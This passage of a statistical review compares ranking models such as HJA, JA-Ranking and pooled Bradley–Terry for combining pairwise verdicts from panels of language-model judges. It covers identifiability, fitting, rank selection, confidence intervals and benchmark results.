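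Making an evaluator's scores sharper can change the consensus just as adding more evaluators of the same type can. In the original panel, the two generalists prefer B by 1.75 points each, or 3.5 in total, and the expert prefers A by 0.5. Multiplying the expert's scores by more than 7 would therefore put A first. The table shows how the consensus and the sensitivities change with the panel.

| Panel | Consensus for A, B, C | Expert's sensitivity | Generalist's sensitivity |
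|---|---|---|---|
| 1 expert, 2 generalists | 0, 1, −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 experts, 2 generalists | 0.67, 0.67, −1.33 | 1.13 | 0.56 |
| 8 experts, 1 generalist | 0.83, 0.58, −1.42 | 1.07 | 0.45 |
| 1 expert with scores multiplied by 7, 2 generalists | 2, 2, −4 | 2.63 | 0.19 |

The generalists' preferences are the same in every row, but their sensitivity falls from 1 to as little as 0.19. A low sensitivity may therefore reflect who else is on the panel.

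A judge with a 3.5-point lead for A over B chooses A 97% of the time, which is not unusual for a language model. One such judge could reverse the consensus against two moderate ones, but not the pooled ranking in this example, because each judge has limited influence on a win rate. If a judge returns the same verdict every time, its estimated lead has no upper limit unless the analyst adds a penalty, so that judge alone could decide the consensus order.

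The choice of panel also affects outcomes in practice. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 pairwise judgments from four families of open-weight language models. Varying the panel's composition changed 18.5% of the pairwise outcomes relative to a panel balanced across the families.

An analyst can reduce this dependence by choosing the weights openly. The proof also works when the consensus is a weighted average of the judges, with weights that add up to 1, as long as the rules for sensitivities and residual weights use those same weights. Giving each model family an equal total weight would stop a family from gaining influence by supplying more judges, and giving the coding expert a weight above 7/9 would put A first. The analyst still has to choose the weights on some basis other than the comparisons.

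*CARE* uses a different convention. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, model judges' scores as a mixture of true quality and shared confounders, such as a liking for long answers. In the version for continuous scores, they take the strongest shared pattern to be quality, on the grounds that quality should affect all the judges while confounders are usually weaker or affect only some of them. (They extract this pattern from the statistical dependence between judges' scores, not from a Bradley–Terry score matrix.)

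For the score matrix in the coding example, the same principle selects the consensus, (0, 1, −1), because its singular value is 2.45 and the residual's is 1.5. If the judges disagreed twice as strongly, the expert's scores would be (2, 0, −2) and each generalist's would be (−1, 1.5, −0.5). The average would not change, but the residual's singular value would rise to 3, so the strongest pattern would be the judges' disagreement over A against B and C.

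Zhao and colleagues recognise that the strongest pattern may not represent quality. They suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify the pattern that does, or choosing a pattern on which the judges' weights are broadly spread. Human ratings are safer if the goal is correctness, since a shared error can be both strong and widespread. HJA avoids the problem because it does not treat its consensus as true quality.

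Yu and colleagues also sketch an extension for comparisons labeled by subject, such as coding or mathematics. Each item would have a consensus score for each subject, and each judge would have a sensitivity for each subject. The model could then distinguish a judge's reliability on coding from an item's quality at coding, which a single table of scores cannot do.

### Disagreement that counts as sensitivity

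The rule that residual patterns must be perpendicular to the consensus is a convention, and comparisons cannot test it. The table shows another split of the coding example that satisfies the centring and scaling rules, has the same consensus, and gives exactly the same probabilities.

| | HJA: sensitivity | HJA: residual | Alternative: sensitivity | Alternative: residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding expert | 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1.5 | 1, −1, 0 |
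| Each generalist | 1 | −0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.5, 0.5, 0 |

In the alternative, the expert follows the consensus more sharply than the generalists do, and their remaining disagreement is entirely about A and B. Someone who knows about the hidden bug might find this the more natural description. In general, for any list of $r$ numbers $a$,

$$\gamma\mu^\top+UV^\top=(\gamma+Ua)\,\mu^\top+U\,(V-\mu a^\top)^\top$$

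so any amount of each residual pattern's overlap with the consensus can move between the sensitivities and the residual. HJA's fitting algorithm uses this identity to restore the perpendicular rule after each update.

The rule has one clear justification, which is that it minimizes the residual's sum of squares. For the expert, that sum is 1.5 under HJA and 2 under the alternative. HJA therefore attributes as much as possible to sensitivity and treats only the rest as disagreement.

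This makes sensitivity depend on choices that seem harmless. Adding an exact copy of B to the coding example lowers the expert's sensitivity from 1 to 0.86 because B then counts twice in the projection, even though B is still one point ahead of A in the consensus. Fixing C's score at zero for every judge, instead of centring the rows, leaves all the probabilities unchanged but raises the expert's sensitivity to 1.3. In an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, the choice between these two constraints does not affect comparisons between items or judges.

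The same problem arises in economists' models of consumer choice. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, consider buyers of household appliances who respond strongly to both rebates and financing offers. These buyers may like both incentives, or their choices may be less affected by factors outside the model, which makes every measured preference look stronger. Hess and Train show that none of the models they examined can separate these explanations. If a model allows only differences in scale, its scale parameter also captures the other kinds of variation.

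The same thing happens in the invented score matrix, whose consensus is (1.5, 1, −1, −1.5).

| | Sensitivity | Residual for A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 0.85 | 0.23, −0.35, 0.35, −0.23 |
| Judge 2 | 1.69 | 0.46, −0.69, 0.69, −0.46 |
| Judge 3 | 0.69 | −0.54, 0.81, −0.81, 0.54 |
| Judge 4 | 0.77 | −0.15, 0.23, −0.23, 0.15 |

Judge 3's scores are judge 1's plus a preference for the longer answers, B and D. The consensus slightly favours the shorter answers, so this preference partly opposes it. HJA counts that part as a drop in sensitivity, from 0.85 to 0.69, and only the rest as disagreement. If the consensus had favoured longer answers, the same preference would have raised judge 3's sensitivity. An analyst who saw only the sensitivities might conclude that judge 3 was less careful than judge 1, even though they differ only in how much they like length.

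Judge 2 has twice judge 1's sensitivity and also twice its residual. This is because $\gamma_k$ multiplies only the consensus, so a judge who is sharper about everything also appears to disagree more. Yu and colleagues give an alternative form in which sensitivity multiplies both parts:

$$S_{ki}=\gamma_k\big(\mu_i+\tilde U_{k1}V_{i1}+\dots+\tilde U_{kr}V_{ir}\big)$$

In this version, judges 1 and 2 have the same weights $\tilde U$ and differ only in sensitivity, which matches how their scores were built. It works only for judges with nonzero sensitivity, since a judge with $\gamma_k=0$ would have no preferences.

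## Fitting the factor model, choosing its rank and measuring uncertainty

HJA's normalisations determine how to split a known score matrix, but the analyst has only noisy counts. For a given number of residual patterns $r$, Yu and colleagues look for the consensus, sensitivities and residual that make those counts most probable. Because the model multiplies unknowns together, the likelihood is not convex, and the iterative algorithm they need could stop at the wrong answer.

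### Checking the comparison graphs

The first step is to check whether each judge's comparison graph is connected. If it is, that judge's own comparisons determine the whole row of scores. If only the pooled graph is connected, the other judges' comparisons can sometimes determine what the judge's own leave open, depending on which pairs the judge compared.

In the invented score matrix, judge 4 compared A with B and B with C. Those two comparisons determined its weights on the two shared patterns, and the weights were enough to predict its score for D, which it had not judged.

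Comparing A with B and C with D would not have been enough. The rows (1, 1, −1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1, 1) each give A and B equal scores and C and D equal scores, so both predict an even split on each pair. Judge 4 would have seen all four items, but we could not tell from those comparisons whether it prefers A to C.

Yu and colleagues give conditions that rule out this problem, but they concern the true score matrix, so the analyst cannot check them directly. A singular or nearly singular information matrix (defined below) is a practical warning sign. The simplest remedy is to have the judge compare a pair that links the separate parts, such as B with C.

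### The algorithm

1. **Start from simple fits.** Fit one Bradley–Terry model to everyone's comparisons and use its scores as the first consensus. Set every sensitivity to 1. Then fit each judge separately, subtract the panel's average from each judge's row, and keep the $r$ largest patterns in what remains.
2. **Update the judges.** Hold the consensus and the residual patterns fixed, and find the best sensitivities and residual weights.
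3. **Update the items.** Hold the judges' numbers fixed, and find the best consensus and residual patterns.
4. **Re-anchor.** Restore the normalisations that the two updates may have broken.
5. **Repeat** steps 2 to 4 until the likelihood almost stops improving.

In the coding example, with unlimited and equal comparisons, the first consensus is the pooled fit, (−0.02, 0.91, −0.89). The starting residuals are already correct, because subtracting the panel's average from the expert's row gives (1, −0.5, −0.5). The later rounds only move the consensus to (0, 1, −1).

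If an item won all of a judge's comparisons, the separate fit in step 1 gives finite scores only with the usual fix of adding half-wins or a penalty.

Steps 2 and 3 are easy because each holds one side of every product fixed. The log-odds are then linear in the remaining unknowns, so each step is a logistic regression with a few constraints. Both steps also include a proximal term, a penalty of $\tau/2$ times the squared change in the parameters, which prevents large jumps. The penalty vanishes as the changes shrink to zero, so it affects the path the algorithm takes but not the location of the maximum.

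The value of $\tau$ can still affect where a run stops. A large $\tau$ makes each round's improvement small, so the stopping rule may end the run before it converges. Yu and colleagues used $\tau=30$ by default but tuned it to 5 and 300 for two of their experiments on real data. The choice of $\tau$ wouldn't matter if every run reached the same maximum, so it is worth tightening the stopping rule and checking whether the likelihood still rises.

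### Re-anchoring

The two updates can leave part of the residual pointing along the consensus. Suppose they produce the alternative split of the coding example, with consensus (0, 1, −1) and residual pattern (1, −1, 0). The expert has a sensitivity of 1.5 and a residual weight of 1, and each generalist has 0.75 and −0.5. Re-anchoring then works as follows:

1. Measure the overlap between the pattern and the consensus. Multiplying them item by item and adding up gives −1, and dividing by the consensus's sum of squares, 2, gives −0.5.
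2. Subtract −0.5 times the consensus from the pattern, which gives (1, −0.5, −0.5).
3. Add −0.5 times each judge's residual weight to that judge's sensitivity. The expert's becomes $1.5-0.5=1$, and each generalist's becomes $0.75+0.25=1$.
4. Rescale the pattern so that its mean square is 1, and divide the judges' weights by the same factor. If there are several patterns, a singular value decomposition also makes them perpendicular and puts them in order of size.

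No prediction changes, because step 3 exactly offsets step 2. The expert's score for B was $1.5\times1-1\times1=0.5$ before re-anchoring and is $1\times1-1\times0.5=0.5$ afterwards. The sensitivities still average 1 because the residual weights sum to zero.

The first step divides by the size of the consensus, so it fails if the judges' scores nearly cancel. Re-anchoring also fails if the weakest residual pattern has almost vanished. In either case the algorithm increases $\tau$ and repeats the round with smaller steps.

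### What the convergence theorem covers

Yu and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges locally. They assume that the likelihood has an isolated maximum, that the run starts close enough to it, and that re-anchoring remains possible. Under these assumptions, the error eventually shrinks by at least a fixed fraction in every round. They do not prove that the simple fits in step 1 are close enough, so a run may converge smoothly to a maximum that is not the best one.

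In simulations with four judges and eight items, the algorithm converged within a few rounds. With real data, it is sensible to try several starting points, as with EM. Another check is to fit an ordinary low-rank model of rank $r+1$ with different software. The two models can represent the same matrices, so a noticeably higher likelihood from the ordinary fit means that the HJA run stopped too early or converged to a suboptimal solution.

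When Yu and colleagues left out re-anchoring, the algorithm recovered the scores less accurately, though it kept much of the order of the items. Re-anchoring never changes a prediction, so both versions have the same maximum likelihood, and their scores would have been identical if both had reached it. The ablation therefore shows that re-anchoring helps the algorithm reach the maximum, perhaps by stopping the residual patterns from drifting towards copies of the consensus. It isn't evidence that HJA's way of splitting the scores is the right one.

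### Choosing the rank

The analyst fits the model with $r=0$, 1, 2 and so on, up to the smaller of $K-1$ and $N-2$, and compares the results. More patterns always fit the existing data at least as well, so the comparison has to allow for the extra parameters. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) does this with a penalty:

$$\text{BIC}(r)=2\mathcal L_r+r(K+N-r-3)\log n$$

Here $\mathcal L_r$ is the smallest negative log-likelihood at rank $r$, $n$ is the total number of comparisons, and the best rank has the lowest BIC. For 10 judges, 20 items, one pattern and 10,000 comparisons, the penalty is

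$$1\times(10+20-1-3)\times\log 10{,}000=26\times9.21\approx239$$

HJA has 54 free parameters and the sensitivity-only model has 28, a difference of 26. The pattern is worth including only if it raises the log-likelihood by at least about 120.

If the items are closely matched and every judge compares all pairs equally often, a pattern must typically move scores by about 0.2 for BIC to include it. By a rough calculation, a pattern half that size would already improve predictions of new comparisons. BIC is therefore a sensible choice if the analyst plans to interpret the patterns, but it can leave out some that help prediction.

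Yu and colleagues prove that BIC converges on the true rank as the same judges compare the same pairs more times. Omitting a real pattern lowers the log-likelihood by an amount that grows in proportion to $n$ and eventually exceeds the penalty for including it. A spurious pattern improves the log-likelihood by only a bounded amount, while its penalty keeps growing. Real judges' preferences probably don't have an exact rank, in which case more data will justify more patterns.

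The penalty also assumes that the comparisons are independent. If a language-model judge always gives the same verdict when a comparison is repeated, running every comparison twice adds no information. But it doubles the apparent gain in log-likelihood while raising the penalty by only $26\times\log2\approx18$, so BIC could favor including a pattern that it would have rejected without the copies.

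Cross-validation chooses the rank that best predicts comparisons left out of the fit. The analyst divides the comparisons into five parts, fits a model of each rank to four of them and measures the probability that the model assigns to the results in the fifth. The analyst repeats this until each part has been left out once, then chooses the rank with the best average. Yu and colleagues use this method for real data and prefer BIC when the model fits well or computing time is limited. If judges saw the same prompts for many pairs, leaving out whole prompts is a stricter test than leaving out random comparisons, because random splitting can put the same prompt's peculiarities in both the fitted and the held-out data.

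### Testing whether a simpler model is enough

A useful method for selecting the rank should choose zero when judges differ only in sensitivity. Yu and colleagues tested five-fold cross-validation on simulated sets of 3,000 comparisons, with candidate ranks from zero to three.

| Simulated judges | Runs that chose rank zero |
|---|---|
| Differ only in sensitivity | 50 of 50 |
| Also share a very small pattern of disagreement | 48 of 50 |
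| 10% of verdicts flipped at random | 48 of 50 |
| Share one structured pattern of disagreement | 0 of 50 |

The third row matters because random errors make judges disagree more without giving them different tastes. Cross-validation rarely misidentified these errors as a shared pattern.

After choosing rank zero, the analyst can test whether the sensitivities are also unnecessary by forming a joint 95% confidence region for their differences from 1. If the region contains zero, a pooled fit may be enough. A joint region is better than ten separate 95% intervals because, if those intervals are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one misses the true value.

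| Simulated judges | Runs compatible with equal sensitivities |
|---|---|
| Identical | 49 of 50 |
| Slightly different sensitivities | 46 of 50 |
| Verdicts flipped at random | 45 of 50 |
| Substantially different sensitivities | 0 of 50 |

In the second row, the judges did differ, but 3,000 comparisons were usually too few for the test to detect it. Passing the test means that the differences are too small to detect with the available data, so Yu and colleagues recommend also reporting how well the simpler model predicts held-out comparisons.

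### Confidence intervals for score differences

The intervals come from the Fisher information, as in JA-Ranking. If a judge prefers one item to another with probability $p$, then $n$ comparisons of the pair give information $np(1-p)$ about the judge's lead, and the standard error of that lead is $1/\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. For example, if the coding expert compares A with B 100 times and prefers A with probability 0.62, the standard error of the lead is $1/\sqrt{100\times0.62\times0.38}=0.21$.

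In HJA, each lead depends on several parameters. Let $g_{kij}$ list how much judge $k$'s lead for $i$ over $j$ changes when each free parameter increases slightly. For example, raising the judge's sensitivity changes the lead at the rate $\mu_i-\mu_j$. Adding up the information from all comparisons gives the Fisher information matrix:

$$\mathcal I=\sum_{k,i<j}n_{kij}\,p_{kij}(1-p_{kij})\,g_{kij}g_{kij}^\top$$

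Its inverse contains the variances and covariances of the estimates. For any quantity $q$ that varies smoothly with the parameters, such as a lead in the consensus, let $a$ list how fast $q$ changes with each parameter. The 95% interval is then

$$\hat q\pm1.96\sqrt{a^\top\mathcal I^{-1}a}$$

The calculation has to use only the parameters left free by the normalisations. Without the normalisations, some changes to the parameters would leave every prediction unchanged, so the matrix would have no inverse.

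Suppose each of the three judges in the coding example compares every pair 100 times, and the estimates equal the true values. The intervals are:

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| B's lead over A in the consensus | 1.00 | 0.76 to 1.24 |
| A's lead over B for the expert | 0.50 | 0.13 to 0.87 |
| The expert's sensitivity | 1.00 | 0.76 to 1.24 |

These data support the conclusions that the panel as a whole prefers B and that the expert prefers A. The expert's standard error falls from 0.21 to 0.19 because comparisons of A and B with C also help estimate the gap between A and B. This small table has as many parameters as free scores, so HJA gives the same precision as separate fits. On a larger panel with few patterns, its intervals would be narrower than those from separate fits.

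### What the intervals leave out

The consensus interval applies only to these three judges. With enough comparisons it would shrink to almost nothing, even though a different panel might rank A first. B's leads over A for the three judges are −0.5, 1.75 and 1.75, with a mean of 1. If the judges were a random sample from a larger population, the standard error of that mean would be 0.75, and the 95% interval for the population's average lead would run from −2.2 to 4.2, which only more judges could narrow.

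The theory also assumes that each judge compares the same pairs more and more times. In three of the four real datasets that Yu and colleagues analyse, judges had compared each observed pair only about two to six times on average. The intervals may still be reasonable, because the low-rank model combines information across pairs, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they are.

If one unusual prompt affects many judges and pairs, the comparisons are not independent, and intervals that assume independence will be too narrow. It is safer to resample whole prompts with replacement, refit the model each time and measure how much the estimates vary.

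The formula assumes the chosen rank is correct. If the model includes a residual pattern that doesn't exist, the direction of that pattern is arbitrary and the theory behind the intervals no longer applies. Intervals for a weak pattern are therefore less reliable than intervals for a lead in the consensus.

### Many raters with few comparisons each

HJA's theory suits a small panel that can answer thousands of questions. Websites often have many visitors who each make a limited number of comparisons. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Fan, Kwon and Zhu, 2025) studies this case. In its model, each rater compares a random selection of pairs, each pair at most once, and the theory lets the numbers of raters and items grow.

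They assume that each rater's score is a smooth function of a few hidden features of the item, which makes the score matrix approximately low-rank. Instead of penalising the nuclear norm of the scores, they use what they call indirect regularisation:

1. Make a table with a row for each rater and a column for each pair of items, and record the observed choices as 1 or 0.
2. Estimate the probabilities behind these choices by least squares, with a nuclear-norm penalty on the table of probabilities.
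3. Convert each estimated probability into a lead by taking its log-odds.
4. Average each item's leads over all the other items to get its score.

The indirect route allows a bound on the largest error in any single score. Earlier guarantees for this kind of model covered average error, which can be small even when the error for one item is large. The proof requires the gradient of the loss to be linear in the fitted table, which is true of squared error but not of the Bradley–Terry likelihood. The indirect route also needs a much wider table, with 780 columns of pairs for 40 items instead of 40 columns of scores.

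If the number of raters grows with the square of the number of items, the number of comparisons needed from each rater hardly depends on the number of items. Fitting a separate model to each rater would require the comparisons per rater to grow at least in proportion to the number of items.

The penalty pulls the estimates towards simpler patterns, so intervals centred on them would be in the wrong place. Fan and colleagues correct this bias with a single step of the Newton–Raphson method, a standard way of improving an estimate from the slope and curvature of the likelihood. If rater $k$'s estimated lead on a pair is $\hat m$ and the rater had a probability $\pi$ of seeing that pair, the corrected lead is

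$$\hat m+\frac{1}{\pi}\cdot\frac{y-\sigma(\hat m)}{\sigma(\hat m)\,(1-\sigma(\hat m))}$$

where $y$ is 1 if the rater chose the first item and 0 otherwise. Pairs that the rater did not see keep their original estimate.

Suppose the true lead is 0.6, the penalised estimate is 0.4, and raters see half of the pairs. The correction changes 0.4 to 3.7 if the rater chose the first item and to −4.6 if the rater chose the second. Neither value is useful on its own, but the average over many raters, including those who did not see the pair, is 0.595, which removes nearly all of the bias. With 780 raters, the standard error of the average lead is at least 0.10.

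Like HJA's consensus, this average describes only the raters in the data. That matters less here because 780 raters, if randomly sampled, are likely to represent a population much better than three judges.

Intervals for one rater need more work because averaging can't remove the noise. Fan and colleagues split the data in half, use each half to correct estimates from the other, and reduce each corrected table to low rank. The low-rank step uses other raters' choices to reduce the noise, though the theory assumes that the analyst knows the right rank.

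They tested the method on data from Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, covering 780 users and 40 videos. They treated how much of each video a user had watched as that user's true score for it, and simulated comparisons of about half of the pairs. In the ranking for all users together, the interval for the top video's rank contained only first place, and the interval for the third video's rank ran from second to eighth.

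For a single user, the intervals were wider. One video that this user ranked 13th or 14th had an interval from 2nd to 20th. Fan and colleagues report that the individual intervals cover the true ranks, but in their table the user's 33rd-ranked video has an interval from 34th to 38th. One user is too few to judge whether such misses happen more often than they should.

### Borrowing strength across tasks

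The same methods apply when the rows of the matrix are tasks instead of judges. A leaderboard may need separate rankings for coding, mathematics and writing but have few votes in some categories. *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion* (Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun, 2026) assumes that a few underlying abilities determine how well each language model does on each task. Votes about coding can then help estimate scores in mathematics. The framework also allows the matrix to be extended to a tensor (a table with more than two dimensions) by adding dimensions such as languages or groups of users.

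They derive the smallest variance that a well-behaved estimator can achieve for quantities such as a score gap or an average win probability. They also correct penalised estimates in one step, as Fan and colleagues do. Close contests carry much more information than lopsided ones, and in large problems this unevenness can make the standard correction magnify errors. To address this, they use score whitening, which divides each prediction error by $p(1-p)$. This multiplies an error on an even contest by 4 and one on a 95% contest by 21. The Newton–Raphson step above uses the same division.

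A model's rank among 30 depends on its score gaps with the other 29. If each gap has its own 95% interval, the chance that at least one interval misses the true gap can be far more than 5%. Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026), in *Low Rank for Rank*, widen the intervals so that all 29 contain the true gaps with 95% probability. They simulate the errors in all the gaps at once, keeping the correlations between them, and record the largest error in each simulation, measured in standard errors. The 95th percentile of these largest errors replaces 1.96 as the multiplier on each standard error.

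If two of a model's 29 rivals are clearly better and 20 are clearly worse, its rank is between 3 and 10. The method then shows that the model is in the top ten, but not whether it is in the top five. An analyst can do the same with HJA, for either the consensus ranking or one judge's ranking, by simulating estimation errors whose covariance is the inverse of the Fisher information matrix.

Before computing these intervals, Li and colleagues refine the low-rank fit, because one badly estimated score near the cutoff can change the top ten. They hold the shared task patterns fixed and re-estimate each model's few coordinates from its own comparisons, then do the same for each task. They use a separate part of the data for each stage.

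In a simulation with 50 tasks, 50 models and 16,000 comparisons, the low-rank method got 18% of the top-ten places wrong, compared with 37% for separate fits. It correctly certified whether a model was in the top ten 29% of the time, compared with 8% for separate fits. But its rank intervals averaged 37 places wide, so most of the ranking within each task remained uncertain.

They also used 81,150 votes from LMArena on 30 models in ten categories. The table shows how many top-ten places each method got wrong when given only some of the votes.

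| Share of votes used | Low-rank fit | Separate fits |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 41% | 48% |
| 10% | 25% | 30% |
| 20% | 21% | 23% |
| 50% | 14% | 13% |

The reference ranking in this comparison came from separate fits to all the votes, which favours separate fits as the samples grow. But Li and colleagues chose the rank, three, by looking at that reference, which someone with only 2% of the votes could not do.

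Rank intervals show a similar reversal. With 20% of the votes, the low-rank method certified Gemini 2.5 Pro as a top-ten model for mathematics in 22% of trials, and the separate fits never did. With all the votes, both methods always certified it, and the separate fits gave a narrower interval, 6.1 places wide compared with 7.4 for the low-rank method.

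## How the models compare on panels of language-model judges

Yu and colleagues tested HJA against the sensitivity-only JA-Ranking and the pooled Bradley–Terry model. HJA predicted judges' held-out choices better on all four real datasets, by six to nine percentage points on three and about one on the fourth. It is less clear whether HJA also produces a better overall ranking, because none of these tests compares its ranking with human votes or another outside standard.

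### The four datasets

All four datasets come from Xu and colleagues, who collected the verdicts for JA-Ranking. Each judge saw a question and two anonymous answers, then chose one or declared a tie. In the table, a cell is one judge's comparisons of one pair of items.

| Dataset | Judges | Items | Comparisons | Cells with data | Comparisons per cell: mean (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 10 | 20 | 9,937 | 1,737 of 1,900 | 5.7 (1–29) |
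| MT-Bench | 20 | 6 | 9,706 | 300 of 300 | 32.4 (10–48) |
| UltraFeedback | 20 | 17 | 9,726 | 2,379 of 2,720 | 4.1 (1–15) |
| In-house | 18 | 45 | 35,839 | 15,374 of 17,820 | 2.3 (1–9) |

The questions and answers in the Chatbot Arena data come from that website, but the judges are ten language models, and the fits do not use the votes of the site's users. MT-Bench is a set of 80 multi-turn questions, and UltraFeedback is a large collection of prompts and answers. For the in-house data, Xu and colleagues took questions from UltraFeedback and collected new answers from 45 more recent models.

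Xu and colleagues deliberately mixed strong and weak judges, from Kimi K2 down to models with seven or eight billion parameters. Their judges therefore probably disagree more than uniformly strong judges would, which favours preference models that allow for disagreement.

### Simulations with known scores

Real data do not come with true scores, so Yu and colleagues began with simulated panels of four judges and eight items, in which the judges' disagreement followed one pattern. They ran 50 simulations for each setting. They first varied the number of comparisons from 400 to 3,000, or about 4 to 27 for each judge on each pair of items. They then fixed the number at 800 and varied the strength of disagreement from 0 to 2. At strength 1, disagreement moves a typical score by 1 point, while the consensus moves it by about 1.2 points. At strength 2, disagreement has the larger effect.

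With more comparisons, HJA improved on every measure, including the consensus order and each judge's own order. Its lead over the pooled and sensitivity-only fits widened as the judges disagreed more.

Separate fits followed by a singular value decomposition were noisier than HJA because they estimate 28 free parameters before the decomposition reduces them to two patterns, whereas HJA estimates 18 from the start.

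Yu and colleagues also simulated judges who differed only in sensitivity, and fitted HJA with one residual pattern it did not need. The extra pattern did little harm, and HJA still did about as well as JA-Ranking, sometimes slightly better. They think HJA sometimes did better because JA-Ranking estimates the logarithm of each sensitivity, which can become numerically unstable when the sensitivity is close to zero.

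### Judges with hidden expertise

Those simulations favour HJA because the judges follow its assumptions. Another simulation violates those assumptions. In it, nine judges compare 12 items on a mixture of tasks, 65% coding and 35% mathematics. Six judges are reliable only on mathematics and three only on coding. Each judge has a sensitivity of about 12 in its own subject and 0.005 in the other, where it is practically guessing. The fitted models see each judge's choices but not the subject of each task.

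Item A leads item B by 1.3 points on coding, and B leads A by 0.8 on mathematics. To define the correct order, Yu and colleagues multiply each lead by the judge's sensitivity in that subject and average over the tasks:

$$\text{Mathematics judge: }\;0.65\times0.005\times1.3-0.35\times12\times0.8\approx-3.36$$

$$\text{Coding judge: }\;0.65\times12\times1.3-0.35\times0.005\times0.8\approx10.14$$

The average over the panel is $(6\times(-3.36)+3\times10.14)/9=1.14$, so A should rank above B. The order is the same if we ignore the judges and weight each item's ability by how common the tasks are, which gives 1.05 for A and 0.48 for B.

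However, A wins only 49% of its comparisons with B across the panel. A coding judge chooses A about 82% of the time. A mathematics judge chooses A about 33% of the time, because it guesses on coding tasks and almost always picks B on mathematics tasks.

| Method | Runs that ranked A above B | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HJA | 48 of 50 | 71.4% |
| Sensitivity-only | 35 of 50 | 54.2% |
| Pooled | 0 of 50 | 55.1% |

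HJA's accuracy is close to the best possible without subject labels. Even a perfect model of a coding judge can predict only the 65% of its choices that concern coding and half of the rest, or 82.5% in total. The limit is 67.5% for a mathematics judge and 72.5% across the whole panel.

HJA's success in ordering A and B is more fragile. Its consensus averages the judges' scores, which correspond to log-odds. The log-odds of choosing A over B are −0.73 for a mathematics judge and 1.55 for a coding judge, and the panel average is only 0.03. The fitted lead also depends on the other ten items. Adding a seventh mathematics judge would lower the average to −0.04, although A would still be the correct choice under Yu and colleagues' definition. HJA can find the two groups of judges without subject labels, but it can't determine how much weight each group deserves.

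### Predicting held-out choices

For the real data, Yu and colleagues fitted each model to 80% of the comparisons and predicted the rest, using 20 random splits. The table shows the average share of correct predictions. The standard deviation across splits was about one percentage point.

| Dataset | HJA | JA-Ranking | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 65% | 58% | 58% |
| MT-Bench | 76% | 70% | 70% |
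| UltraFeedback | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| In-house | 62% | 61% | 61% |

JA-Ranking and the pooled model score almost the same because this measure counts only whether a model predicts the right winner, and neither model's predicted winner for a pair changes from judge to judge. A measure that scored the predicted probabilities would be a fairer test of JA-Ranking.

HJA's advantage is good evidence that some judges order the items differently from the rest of the panel. A single outlier judge cannot explain the advantage on MT-Bench or UltraFeedback. Each of the 20 judges made roughly 5% of the comparisons, so even changing every prediction for one judge from wrong to right would raise accuracy by only about five percentage points.

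The table is much weaker evidence about the quality of HJA's consensus ranking. HJA predicts each judge's choices from that judge's own scores, so it can predict well even if averaging the scores across judges gives a poor ranking.

### Close pairs

Yu and colleagues also measured accuracy on closely matched pairs. They took up to 20 pairs whose win rates across the panel were closest to 50% in the training data and divided them into three groups. Each cell below gives the percentage of correct predictions for HJA, JA-Ranking and the pooled model, in that order.

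| Dataset | Closest to 50% | Middle group | Furthest from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 68 / 58 / 57 | 69 / 54 / 54 | 67 / 50 / 51 |
| MT-Bench | 74 / 62 / 62 | 84 / 78 / 78 | 89 / 86 / 86 |
| UltraFeedback | 69 / 55 / 55 | 68 / 58 / 58 | 71 / 60 / 60 |
| In-house | 60 / 58 / 57 | 56 / 56 / 56 | 58 / 59 / 59 |

If a panel splits evenly over a pair, a model that predicts the same winner for every judge is right about half the time. HJA can do better by predicting different winners for different judges. These results show that the judges disagree in predictable ways on the public datasets, but not that HJA is better at identifying the superior of two similar items. On the in-house data, the differences between models are far smaller than the variation between data splits.

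The six items in the MT-Bench row make only 15 pairs, so the limit of 20 includes them all. The three groups are therefore thirds of the whole dataset, and the row doesn't isolate close pairs.

Close pairs also have limited influence on the accuracy of a ranking. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) studied common checks on judges, such as whether their choices are consistent, in a simulation and on two collections of human-rated texts. Close pairs largely determined the results of these checks, which correlated only weakly with how well a judge's ranking matched the reference. Pairs that were far apart had more effect on that match. So although HJA's advantage on close pairs helps predict a particular judge's verdicts, it may do little to improve the overall ranking.

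### Adding noisy judges

A ranking should not change much when a few unreliable judges join the panel. Yu and colleagues added up to ten noisy judges and measured the percentage of items that kept their exact position from each method's original ranking. The percentages are again for HJA, JA-Ranking and the pooled model.

| Dataset | 1 noisy judge | 5 noisy judges | 10 noisy judges |
|---|---|---|---|
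| Chatbot Arena | 95 / 77 / 47 | 85 / 51 / 33 | 82 / 46 / 21 |
| MT-Bench | 100 / 67 / 92 | 100 / 67 / 87 | 100 / 67 / 85 |
| UltraFeedback | 81 / 83 / 57 | 65 / 63 / 32 | 67 / 62 / 30 |
| In-house | 94 / 65 / 35 | 83 / 43 / 18 | 33 / 36 / 12 |

HJA was clearly the most stable method on Chatbot Arena, and on the in-house data when there were up to five noisy judges. On UltraFeedback it was level with JA-Ranking. Yu and colleagues adjusted HJA's step-size setting for the UltraFeedback runs with more than a little noise, so its small lead there is weak evidence that it is better.

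The measure is strict, especially for a short list. JA-Ranking's 67% on MT-Bench means that four of the six items kept their places, which could result from a single swap between two neighbours.

More importantly, the test compares each method's ranking after noise is added with that same method's ranking before. This measures stability, not correctness, so a method that always listed the items alphabetically would score 100%.

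### One biased source as large as the panel

A consistent bias does not cancel out the way random noise tends to. In a stress test, Yu and colleagues added one biased source that made about as many comparisons as all the real judges together. When exactly one of the two items was in the bottom third of HJA's original ranking, the source chose that item. Otherwise it chose at random.

The table shows the Spearman correlation between each method's rankings before and after the source joined, averaged over 20 runs. The last column shows what the correlation would be if the whole favoured group moved to the top and nothing else changed.

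| Dataset | HJA | Sensitivity-only | Pooled | Favoured group moved to the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.03 | −0.26 |
| MT-Bench | 0.23 | −0.12 | −0.11 | −0.37 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.62 | −0.27 | −0.26 | −0.25 |
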